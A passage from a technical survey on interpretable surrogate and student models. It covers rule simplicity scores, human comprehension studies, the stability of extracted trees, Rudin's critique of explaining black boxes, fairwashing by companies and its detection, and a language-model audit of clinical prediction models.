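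PART's lists grew least, but RIPPER's were the shortest. Size matters more to the doctor than growth, because a list that triples from two rules to six is still easier to read than a tree that doubles from 40 leaves to 80. A few extreme cases can also distort the average growth. For unweighted C4.5 trees with 40% labeled, the mean growth was 3.95 and the standard deviation 15.12. One tree growing about 110-fold would be enough to produce both figures, even if the other 54 only doubled.

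The simplicity scores also varied widely around their averages. Unweighted C4.5 trees averaged 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. Most of these trees must therefore have scored near 0 or 1, so the average is roughly the share of datasets on which the tree had fewer than about 40 leaves.

Grau and colleagues combined accuracy and simplicity into a single score, utility:

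$$\text{utility} = 0.6\,\kappa' + 0.4 \times \text{simplicity}$$

where $\kappa'$ is Cohen's kappa rescaled to run from 0 to 1. RIPPER with rough-set weights had the highest utility, which is why they recommend it as the best compromise. But the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are misleading. Kappa normally runs from −1 to 1, so rescaling it halves every difference. An increase of 0.1 in kappa adds 0.03 to utility, while an increase of 0.1 in simplicity adds 0.04. The score favors short rules over accurate ones, contrary to what the weights suggest.

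With 10% labeled, this formula gives RIPPER with rough-set weights a utility of 0.82 and PART with the same weights 0.80. PART would score higher if the weight on kappa were above roughly 0.86 instead of 0.6. The 30 in the simplicity formula also affects the ranking. Suppose the doctor can choose between 12 rules with a kappa of 0.53 and 25 rules with a kappa of 0.58. The shorter list scores higher, 0.85 to 0.82, but if she is willing to read long lists and replaces the 30 with 60, the longer one does, 0.87 to 0.86. Grau and colleagues say that experts should set these values for each application.

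They also found that the number of rules rose almost in proportion to the number of training cases, and that pseudo-labeled cases added no more rules than truly labeled ones. They credit the weighting for this, but that experiment included no unweighted student for comparison.

### Are shorter rules easier to understand?

Grau and colleagues counted rules as a stand-in for whether a person could work through the whole model, but did not test the rules on people. In a later application, *Interpretable Semi-Supervised Classifier for Predicting Cancer Stages*, Grau, Sengupta and Nowe (2021) write that the trees and rule lists can aid clinicians. Experiments with human readers suggest that length is only one of several things that matter.

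In one of these experiments, 63 volunteers used decision trees with up to 30 questions, extracted from neural networks for loan decisions or for the Cleveland heart-disease records. They made more mistakes and took longer with larger trees. Size slowed them down most when they had to say whether a given feature could affect the outcome, which means checking many branches, and less when they only had to classify one case.

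Half the trees came from TREPAN and half from a variant that prefers general features, such as gender, to specific ones, such as being self-employed. People used the variant's trees more accurately and quickly, even after the analysis controlled for tree size. The two kinds had nearly the same fidelity, at 92.7% and 92.6% for loans and 89.2% and 88.2% for heart disease. The choice of features can therefore make a tree easier to read with little loss of fidelity, and a count of rules does not measure this effect.

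A count also ignores how much of the model a person has to read. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, had 69 people answer 98 questions about small trees. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each split and the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question, and found that this depth affected difficulty most. They propose judging a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves. A balanced tree with 32 leaves and a list of 31 rules plus a default would have almost identical simplicity scores, but the tree classifies any patient in five questions, while the list can take 31 checks.

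This may help explain what Bastani and colleagues found when they tested the output of their extraction algorithm. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a 31-node tree and a shorter rule list, both describing the same random forest for diabetes risk. The students answered more questions correctly with the tree (p = 0.02). They had the most trouble with the rule list when they needed to notice that only its first three lines mattered for patients on arthritis medication. Only 65% got this question right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. A rule in the middle of a list applies only to patients whom every earlier rule missed, so readers have to take the earlier rules into account to understand it.

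The comparison used only one tree and one list, so the list may just have been difficult. In a second test, on a program that balances a pole on a cart, the students did about equally well with a 15-node tree and a set of unordered rules.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) also found that rules are harder to use when they have to be read in order. Seventy undergraduates made predictions with five kinds of rule-based model, and they were least accurate with the only kind that connected its rules with "else if". They took less than half as long with the most concise method's rules as with RIPPER's. PART's rules also have to be read in order, so the doctor might prefer a C4.5 tree even if the PART list has fewer rules.

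Studies disagree on whether trees are the easiest format to understand. Piltaver and colleagues describe one in which 50 students judged trees more comprehensible than rules, and another in which business students did best with decision tables. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites an experiment in which structured if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when people had to find the conditions that lead to an action. The best format probably depends on what the reader wants to do. In *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), people predicting an image classifier's output were right 74.7% of the time with a tree as the surrogate and 62.8% with a linear formula, and they spent about as long on each. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the tree's true advantage could be much smaller.

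Longer rules and new concepts may mainly slow readers down, with weaker effects on their accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found this in six experiments with 100 people each, which varied the length of the rules, how often conditions were repeated, and how many new concepts the rules defined. A new concept is a name for a combination of conditions, such as "high-risk heart" for an abnormal electrocardiogram with high cholesterol. As *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) points out, a name like this shortens the rules but gives the reader one more idea to process.

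Readers also prefer different formats. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read four versions of financial decision models: a formula that multiplies features together, and three simplified rules. With every version, they correctly identified a feature's effect 92% to 100% of the time. But finance and risk staff chose the "directional" rule in 57% of cases and the point-based rules in 29%, while for AI researchers the figures were 18% and 72%. A researcher who picks the format he finds clearest could therefore easily pick the wrong one for the doctor.

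Some simple ideas also need many rules. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a boundary where two features are equal. The rule "ill if the first reading is higher than the second" is easy to understand, but an ordinary tree compares each feature with fixed thresholds, so it must approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. If both readings are spread evenly over the same range, the tree needs about 10 leaves to be right on 95% of cases and about 50 to be right on 99%. Adding the difference between the readings as a feature would reduce the tree to a single split.

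It may be better to measure understanding directly. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes experiments in which people learned to use trees to spot suspected cancer. The researchers then trained a model to predict how well people would understand a tree, and used its predictions to choose among trees for Crohn's disease. People understood the chosen trees better and classified more cases correctly. The doctor could run a similar test on a small scale by giving a few colleagues two candidate trees and some patients to classify.

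### Readable rules that a doctor might reject

One tree from the iterative grey box, which adds only the most confident pseudo-labels in each round, was published as an example of a readable student. The tree is for the smaller breast-cancer dataset, which has 64 patients and 52 healthy people. One of its rules classifies a person as a patient if she is over 37, has a HOMA score of at most 2.36 and has a glucose level above 91.5. HOMA estimates insulin resistance from fasting glucose and insulin.

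The rule is easy to follow, but a doctor would have good reason to doubt it. A fasting glucose of 92 mg/dL is normal, and a fairly low HOMA score is usually a good sign. The developers say that people who fit the rule "most probably are patients", which could be true only in a dataset where over half the people have breast cancer. Among women in general, a great many would fit the rule and very few of them would have the disease.

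The developers also concluded that age was the most significant feature, because it was at the top of the tree. But their student was a randomized tree, which considers only a random selection of features at each split, so a different selection could have put another feature at the top.

Bastani and colleagues showed one of their extracted trees to a physician. For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk of diabetes if they had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The pattern was present in both the records and the forest, but a hospital that relied on it might stop offering preventive care to the people it had helped. Reading the tree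 made it possible to find this problem, but only for someone with medical knowledge.

### Would a second run give the same rules?

If the doctor runs the whole procedure again and gets a tree with different questions, she may wonder which tree to believe. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) distinguishes structural stability, which is how similar the trees are, from prediction stability, which is how closely the models agree on the same cases. It measures both by training 20 models with different random seeds. Trees can agree on nearly every patient while using different features, particularly when several features carry much the same information.

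How much this matters depends on what the tree is for. Zhou and colleagues, who developed approximation trees, note that a tree that replaces the black box correctly explains its own predictions, even if chance partly determined its structure. If the tree is meant to explain the black box, its structure has to be reproducible. An auditor could not justify reporting that cholesterol comes first in a forest's decisions if a second tree trained on the same forest's labels split first on age.

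The basic grey box is fairly stable when the forest and the 900 patients stay the same. C4.5 grows the same tree every time, but RIPPER may produce different rules because it randomly sets aside some cases for pruning. Methods that make up patients are less stable, because each run trains on different ones.

Approximation trees deal with this by making up more cases until the choice of question is no longer a matter of luck. At each node, the algorithm compares the best split with each of its rivals on the Gini index, $1 - \sum_j p_j^2$, which is 0 when all cases in a group have the same label. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the observed gap between two splits after $n$ pseudo-labeled cases, and let $\hat\sigma^2/n$ be the estimated variance of that gap. The chance that a fresh sample of the same size would prefer the rival is about

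$$p = \Pr\left(Z > \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|\hat\Delta|}{\sqrt{2}\,\hat\sigma}\right)$$

where $Z$ has a standard normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both the current sample and the imagined new one are subject to chance. Adding up $p$ over all the rivals gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them would win in a second run.

If that chance is too high, the algorithm increases the sample to

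$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk and $z_\alpha$ is the value that $Z$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Suppose that after 1,000 made-up patients there is a 30% chance that a new sample would prefer age to cholesterol, and the auditor will accept 10%. Then $z_p = 0.52$, $z_\alpha = 1.28$, and the algorithm needs about 6,000 patients. The closer the race, the more it needs: halving the gap between the splits quadruples the sample. Two equally good splits would keep it sampling forever, so Zhou and colleagues stopped at 500,000 cases per node in their tests on real data.

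Even a small risk that each split will change on a second run adds up over a whole tree. A tree with six layers, counting the top split and the leaves, can have 31 splits. If each split has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the chance that they all do is $0.95^{31}$, or about 20%. For a 90% chance of repeating the entire tree, each split would need a 99.7% chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. For each dataset, they extracted a tree 100 times from the same random forest. For comparison, they grew trees from a single batch of made-up cases nine times the size of the training data. Two trees counted as the same only if all their features and thresholds matched.

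| Dataset | Different trees in 100 runs, single batch | Different trees in 100 runs, approximation trees | Runs that gave the most common approximation tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate simulations | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
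| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |

On five of the eight datasets, the single-batch method never gave the same tree twice, and on the breast-cancer data it gave 99 different trees. The approximation trees were far more stable. They were often more stable than the 10% risk per split would suggest, because adding up the risks over all rival splits overstates the total risk.

Both kinds of tree matched the forest about equally well, on roughly 80% of cases or more. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a high fidelity score that the tree is reproducible, because many other trees may describe the forest just as well and read quite differently.

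A stable tree can be used to shorten a questionnaire. The depression questionnaire has 88 questions, but the most common approximation tree diagnoses a person after at most five of them and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. Although only 836 people had filled in the questionnaire, some splits still needed the full 500,000 made-up respondents.

Bastani and colleagues measured stability less strictly, by the share of corresponding nodes that had the same question in two trees extracted from the same forest. With 2,000 made-up cases per node, the share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, the shares rose to 0.67 and 0.25, so a third of the questions still differed under their method.

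### Stabilizing other kinds of student

Approximation trees work only for learners that choose one split at a time. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) compares whole students instead. Its method produces many candidates, groups those with the same structure, and finds the candidate that best matches the black box. It then calculates the chance that a new sample would favor a different structure, and generates more cases if that chance is above 5%.

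They tested it on decision trees three splits deep, falling rule lists (rule lists in which the risk decreases from top to bottom) and short formulas. The table shows how many of 100 runs produced the most common structure. Trees count as the same here if they split on the same features in the same places, even if the thresholds differ.

| Student | Data | With 1,000 made-up cases | With up to 100,000 |
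|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | mammography | 44 | 100 |
| Decision tree | breast cancer | 11 | 94 |
| Falling rule list | mammography | 21 | 94 |
| Falling rule list | breast cancer | 33 | 100 |
| Formula | mammography | 66 | 83 |
| Formula | breast cancer | 48 | 95 |

Approximation trees did much worse in the same test on breast-cancer data, where their most common structure appeared in only 14 of 100 runs. One likely reason is that a different early split changes everything below it. But the comparison also limited them to 100,000 cases. In the earlier study, which allowed 500,000, the most common tree appeared in 69 runs on breast-cancer data, even though those trees were deeper and counted as the same only if their thresholds matched.

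The generic method has its own limit, because the number of possible students grows rapidly with their size. The breast-cancer data have 30 features. A full tree three questions deep has seven questions, so there are $30^7$, or about 22 billion, ways to assign features to them. A tree seven questions deep has 127 questions and about $10^{187}$ ways. Many of these trees perform almost identically, and telling them apart takes more cases than a computer can handle. At a depth of seven, the method did not make the breast-cancer trees more stable. Zhou and colleagues conclude that very complex students can't be stabilized with a feasible amount of computation, which is another reason for the auditor to keep the tree small.

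A stable tree can also give a false impression of certainty. The competing breast-cancer trees differed largely in how they arranged the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which all measure size. With enough cases, the method will choose radius for the first question nearly every time, even if perimeter is only slightly worse. A reader could easily conclude that the forest relies on radius and not on perimeter. Listing the close alternatives next to the tree would be more informative.

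The choice of made-up cases can have a similar effect. Drawing each feature separately made the shallow trees more stable than staying close to real cases did, because the inputs varied more widely and revealed more differences between candidates. Some of those differences may involve combinations of features that real patients hardly ever have, so the extra stability could come from unrealistic cases.

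### When the black box changes too

All of these experiments kept the black box fixed. Its labels are easy to get, so an auditor can nearly always reduce the variation that comes from made-up cases by labeling more of them. But the forest itself would have been different if the cardiologists had examined another 100 patients, and only more diagnoses can reduce that variation.

The stopping rule for approximation trees takes some account of this. For certain random forests, statisticians can estimate how much a prediction would vary if the training data were drawn again. Zhou and colleagues use this estimate to test whether the forest's predictions within a node differ by more than such variation would explain. If they don't, a further split would probably reflect chance in the training data. On simulated data with one real split, that split passed the test in 497 of 500 trees, and no other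 split ever passed. On the depression questionnaire and on records of criminal defendants, the trees reached their size limit before the test would have stopped them, so the forests had found more real structure than a small tree could show. The test does not show whether a forest trained on data from other people would have led to a different tree.

This uncertainty matters to the doctor, whose rules are supposed to be about heart disease, but it need not concern an auditor, who has to describe the forest the hospital runs. The doctor can estimate it roughly by drawing 100 patients at random from her 100, with repeats allowed, training a new forest on them, and growing a new tree from its labels. If she does this 20 times and the electrocardiogram comes first in 18 of the trees, she has some reason to trust that question. If the first question keeps changing, she has little reason to trust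 it, however many pseudo-labeled patients support it. The 2022 study warns that this kind of resampling may give a wrong estimate of the black box's uncertainty and can be slow, though with 100 patients and an ordinary forest it would take only minutes.

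## Can the student be trusted as an explanation of the black box?

The hospital's forest could reach its answers in a different way from the auditor's tree, even if the tree matches it on 94% of patients, is short enough to read and comes out the same each time it is trained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that where wrong predictions can do serious harm, people should train a readable model directly instead of explaining a black box with a second model.

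### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong about the black box, because if the two always matched, the black box would be unnecessary. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the black box on one case in ten, and a reader who can't tell which cases those are has reason to doubt all its explanations.

An auditor who can query the black box can largely avoid this problem, because she can run both models on any patient and see whether they agree. She can also measure fidelity rule by rule. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for querying decision trees, treats the confidence of each leaf in a surrogate tree as the estimated chance that the black box gives the same answer for cases reaching that leaf. Readers can use these estimates to see which rules are less likely to match the black box.

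Rudin's objection that a surrogate can match the black box while using different features is harder to answer. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores. Race mattered in the formula even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so including race may have helped the linear formula approximate the nonlinear effects of those two features. She would call such a formula a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

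Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

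She explains this with the Rashomon set, which contains all models with near-best accuracy. Limited data is often not enough to identify a single best model, so the set may be large, and a large set probably includes a simple model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* adds that models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different features. This strengthens Rudin's objection to surrogates, because a student that predicts as well as the black box may still rely on different features.

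### Agreeing for the wrong reason

Suppose a hospital's black box predicts disease exactly when systolic blood pressure is above 140 and ignores everything else. Of the 1,000 patients on record, all 300 whose pressure is above 140 take blood pressure tablets, and none of the others do. The student is a decision tree with a single split, on whether the patient takes the tablets.

| Blood pressure above 140 | Takes tablets | Patients on record | Black box | Student |
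|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 300 | disease | disease |
| no | no | 700 | no disease | no disease |
| yes | no | 0 | disease | no disease |
| no | yes | 0 | no disease | disease |

Both questions have the same information gain on these records, so the learning algorithm won't necessarily choose blood pressure. The student's fidelity is 100%, and it would still be 100% on a test set held back from the 1,000 patients. But the student disagrees with the black box about a new patient who has a blood pressure of 170 and has never seen a doctor. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) uses two perfectly correlated features in much the same way to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead.

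The auditor can find the right feature with two queries. She takes the record of a treated patient, changes "takes tablets" to "no", and sees that the prediction stays the same. She then restores the tablets, lowers the blood pressure to 120, and sees the prediction change.

Sampling each feature separately, as TREPAN largely does, would also help here, because about 42% of the made-up patients would fall into the two empty rows and the tree would split on blood pressure. The unusual combinations that can distort a fidelity score also help distinguish such features.

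### Where the argument has less force

If the doctor deletes her forest and diagnoses patients with the tree, the tree's rules are the real reasons for its diagnoses. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations doesn't apply, because no other model is left to explain. The grey-box classifier works this way when its student makes the final predictions. This approach is easier to defend as a way of training the kind of model Rudin recommends than as an explanation of the forest. The doctor still has to check whether the rules are correct, because a rule based on whether patients take tablets would miss untreated patients.

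The auditor may be unable to replace the forest. A surrogate is most useful to her as a source of things to check, such as the odd link between nail infections and diabetes risk in the tree that Bastani and colleagues showed to a physician.

Direct training also needs enough labels. The Florida data cover thousands of people, while the doctor has only 100 diagnoses. Many trees will fit those 100 equally well, but not all of them will predict well for new patients, and she can't tell from the diagnoses alone which ones will. Pseudo-labels give her another way to choose among them. In the original grey-box study, trees trained with pseudo-labels clearly outperformed directly trained trees when labels were scarce.

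Rudin proposes that organizations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The same rule would improve studies of grey boxes, since the 2020 study by Grau and colleagues omitted that comparison.

### How accurate are directly trained trees?

With plenty of labels, a single well-optimized tree is often nearly as accurate as a black box. In *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, Heile, Seltzer, Rudin and colleagues (2026) compared such trees with XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on 17 datasets. The single trees were 1.8 percentage points less accurate on average. The gap was below one point on six datasets, between one and two on five, and above two on six, with a maximum of 6.6.

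The table gives accuracy on seven of the datasets. The hybrid is a sequence of small trees. Each tree predicts the cases it can handle and passes the rest to the next tree. At most a quarter of all cases reach XGBoost.

| Dataset | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy-aging poll | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Home-equity credit | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Bank | 90.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
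| California | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Spam | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Phishing | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Wine | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |

Heile and colleagues write that single trees match black boxes mainly on noisy data, where a complex model presumably has little more to learn. On cleaner data, a small gap can matter. On the phishing dataset, the single tree is only two points behind XGBoost but makes about 77% more errors. Over all 17 datasets, the hybrid reduces the average gap to 0.4 points. But it gives no readable reasons for the cases it passes to XGBoost, which may include a hospital's hardest patients.

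Ordinary trees can be much further behind. In *XNNTab* (2025), their F1 scores, averaged over the classes, were 0.015 to 0.19 below XGBoost's on seven datasets. Part of the difference comes from the learning algorithm. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites an average gap of 1 to 2 points between trees built one question at a time and the best possible trees, and up to 10 points on some datasets. Rudin complained that people judge interpretable models by algorithms from the 1980s.

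The grey-box experiments also used older learners, so direct training may work better than their results suggest. But a better search might not help much with 100 patients, because it can also fit chance patterns in a small sample more closely.

The doctor can't easily tell in advance which kind of readable model will do best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven interpretable methods on 79 two-class datasets and found no stable ranking. Dataset characteristics, such as size or how much the classes overlap, didn't reliably predict which method would do best either. She would have to compare several methods on data from patients not used in training.

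### Surrogates chosen to look fair

A company might choose a misleading surrogate on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company with an unfair black box could give an auditor a readable surrogate that looks fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favorable prediction. Their program searches for rule lists with a low value of

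$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much unfairness and length count.

The black boxes were random forests that predicted income from US census records and reoffending from the Florida records. Aïvodji and colleagues had each forest label a group of people assumed to be demanding an explanation, then generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings. They picked the list with the highest fidelity among those that were at most half as unfair as the forest.

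| Prediction | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

On the income data, being male ranked second in importance for the forest but last for the rule list. The reoffending result is much less convincing, because the list disagrees with the forest on a quarter of the people. A list that gave everyone the same prediction would have no unfairness by this measure, so a list can easily look fair if it doesn't have to match the forest.

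Aïvodji and colleagues also produced explanations for individual predictions. For each of 2,634 women whom the forest had predicted to have a low income, they found a rule list that gave her the same prediction and had no unfairness among people similar to her. This test is very easy to pass, since a list that predicts a low income for everybody would pass it. An explanation that has to fit only one decision is therefore weak evidence about how the black box works.

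An auditor who can run the forest herself can detect the manipulation in the income example by comparing the rule list's average signed errors for men and women. The difference between the sexes shrank by about 7 points, so these average errors must differ by at least that much. This check follows from the proof by Balagopalan and colleagues. The auditor could also train her own student instead of accepting the company's.

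An auditor may still not be querying the model the company uses on its customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a platform that answers auditors with a fair model while running a discriminatory one on its users. An auditor can't detect this from the platform's answers alone, so the paper proposes checking some of them against another source. On the census data, checking 127 of 750 answers gave a 70% chance of detection, even though the method had to guess people's sex from their names, with 94.2% accuracy.

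Later work suggests that fairwashing will be hard to prevent. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading surrogates can also fit people outside the group they were made for, and can work for other black boxes. They propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, the apparent fairness of any one surrogate is poor evidence about the black box. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that comparing fidelity between groups can also raise suspicion, but that fairwashing can't be completely eliminated in general.

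### What readers conclude from a surrogate

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such surrogates change people's minds. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to decide who gets bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. Their "black box" was a readable set of rules, so some of the students could judge the model itself.

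In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three surrogates, then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
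| Surrogate with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance. The fidelity scores differed by less than two points, so they told the students almost nothing. The researchers had also warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. COMPAS illustrates the opposite danger, since a surrogate that includes race can make a model appear to use race when it doesn't. A surrogate that leaves race out can also hide a model's use of it.

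Six other students could explore several explanations, including ones that described the model's behavior separately by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the model. That is encouraging, but with only six people, the true share who would trust it could be anywhere from almost none to over 60%.

### An audit with known answers

It is hard to tell whether an auditor has missed something in a real black box, so Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws themselves. From a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, they used the 11,749 who joined earliest for training and the rest for testing. For each of two outcomes (death within six months, and death or dependency at six months), they trained a logistic regression, an additive model, boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each of these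 eight models, for a total of 32 models.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send patient records to a model and receive predictions, but could not inspect the model's internals. It was told about three kinds of problem in the prompt, but not that anyone had planted them. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times, and a program judged its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. For comparison, Liu and Yang wrote a script to search for the same kinds of problem.

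| Planted flaw | Example | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk too low in a subgroup | women with loss of half the visual field | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | risk drops suddenly above age 78 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three on each of 24 flawed models. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 23 of them. The flaw it missed involved the weakest of the reversed risk factors. The script found all 24 flaws, but its writers knew what to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors.

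GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula as a surrogate for every model. Its formulas differed from the models' log-odds by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for formulas that an analyst's standard procedure fitted to the same models. For a patient with a risk near 50%, these differences are about 3 and 5 percentage points. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42, and even the analyst's shorter formulas are hard to read.

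These averages are also too coarse to reveal the planted flaws. In one model, the flaw lowered the log-odds by 1.0 for 7% of patients, enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. A surrogate that missed this flaw but was otherwise perfect would differ from the model's log-odds by only 0.07 on average, a smaller error than either set of formulas had. An auditor can therefore overlook a dangerous error even when her surrogate has an excellent fidelity score. She needs to search for errors directly, as both GPT-6 Astra and the script did.

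GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed the test. Most of those described something that was present in the model but small, and 15% of the 1,089 described something that the program couldn't find at all. Even on the clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. When a model had a planted flaw, it nearly always came first in the list, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance whether a model had one, so she would have to check each report with further queries.

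The study covers one language model and one dataset, and the flaws were large and of kinds named in the prompt. It shows that queries can uncover a lot, but not that they would uncover an unexpected kind of flaw. It also gives Rudin some support, because with over 11,000 labeled patients, the logistic regressions ranked the risks of later patients at least as well as the neural networks and boosted trees did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.794 compared with 0.789 to 0.792.

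### Which claims can a student support?

A student best supports claims about the black box's predictions on the kinds of input the auditor has tested. If the tree matched the forest on 94% of randomly chosen patients, she can report that figure with its margin of error, along with the fidelity of each rule. She can't assume these figures hold for patients unlike those in the test. An exact copy of the forest would match it on every input, but it is often too large to read.

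A claim about which features the black box uses needs separate evidence. If the tree splits on cholesterol, the auditor should change the cholesterol value in some records and see whether the forest's predictions change. The auditor should also change features together if they usually occur together. For example, if the forest predicts disease when either of two symptoms is present, removing only one from a patient who has both won't change the prediction, even though the forest uses both.

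A feature's absence from the tree is only weak evidence that the forest ignores it. To test whether the forest uses sex, the auditor could switch the recorded sex of 300 randomly chosen patients. If no prediction changes, the switch would probably change the predictions for at most about 1% of all patients. The forest could still treat men and women differently through other features related to sex, so she also has to compare its predictions for the two groups.

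A student can't show what causes heart disease. Liu and Yang collected 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had found in the eight clean models and tested them on the later patients. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Of the relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33% held up, about the same as the 30% for relationships from an ordinary statistical scan. Even the relationships that held up are only associations. Queries can show that lowering the cholesterol value in a record changes the forest's prediction, but finding out whether lowering a patient's cholesterol prevents disease requires medical evidence, such as a clinical trial.

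## What changes when the labeler is a large language model?

Instead of training a forest, the doctor could ask a large language model to diagnose the 900 patients. It wouldn't need any of her 100 diagnoses, because its training text already contains a lot about heart disease. Its mistakes would come from that text or from the wording of her request, not from a misdiagnosed patient among the 100. She could also use all 100 diagnoses to test it. If it got 80 right, its true accuracy would probably be between 71% and 87%.

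Language models can also label text, such as clinical notes, which has no columns like age and cholesterol for a decision tree to split on. They can also describe features and rules in words, so a student model can learn from those as well as from the labels.

### How good are labels from a model that has seen no examples?

In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) had four language models classify cases from six datasets without any labeled examples. Accuracy was about 93% on records of people's personality traits. On the small breast-cancer dataset that produced the doubtful glucose rule, it was 54% to 57%, while labeling everyone a cancer patient would have scored 55%. The doctor would have to test a model on her own patients to find out how accurate it is for them.

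When Qiu and colleagues hid the names of the features and classes, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on average. The models clearly use the meaning of the names, but this figure probably overstates how much. On a set of brain-tumor records, the accuracy of three of the four models fell from over 85% to about 34%, well below chance. They had probably found a real pattern but swapped the two anonymous classes. Without that dataset, the average drop is 16 points.

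### Readable conditions for text

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds rules about text whose conditions come from inside the language model. The more obvious conditions would be words, as in "if the message contains *free*, predict spam". The black boxes were small language models, each fine-tuned (trained further) on one classification task. Fine-tuning needed between 896 and 1,800 labeled examples for each two-class task, and it raised accuracy on test texts from 50–76% to 85.5–98%.

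J-Miner builds a rule in four steps:

1. At each position in the text, take the model's internal state in each of its upper layers and convert it into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. Keep the three highest-scoring words.
2. Pool these words into one set for the whole text, leaving out the class names and the words of the prompt.
3. Drop words that are in fewer than 3% of the sets, and keep the 16 that best separate the texts by the classifier's label.
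4. Fit a rule to the classifier's labels, using the presence or absence of these 16 words in a text's set as conditions.

The score in step 3 is

$$\Delta(v) = |\pi_1(v) - \pi_0(v)|$$

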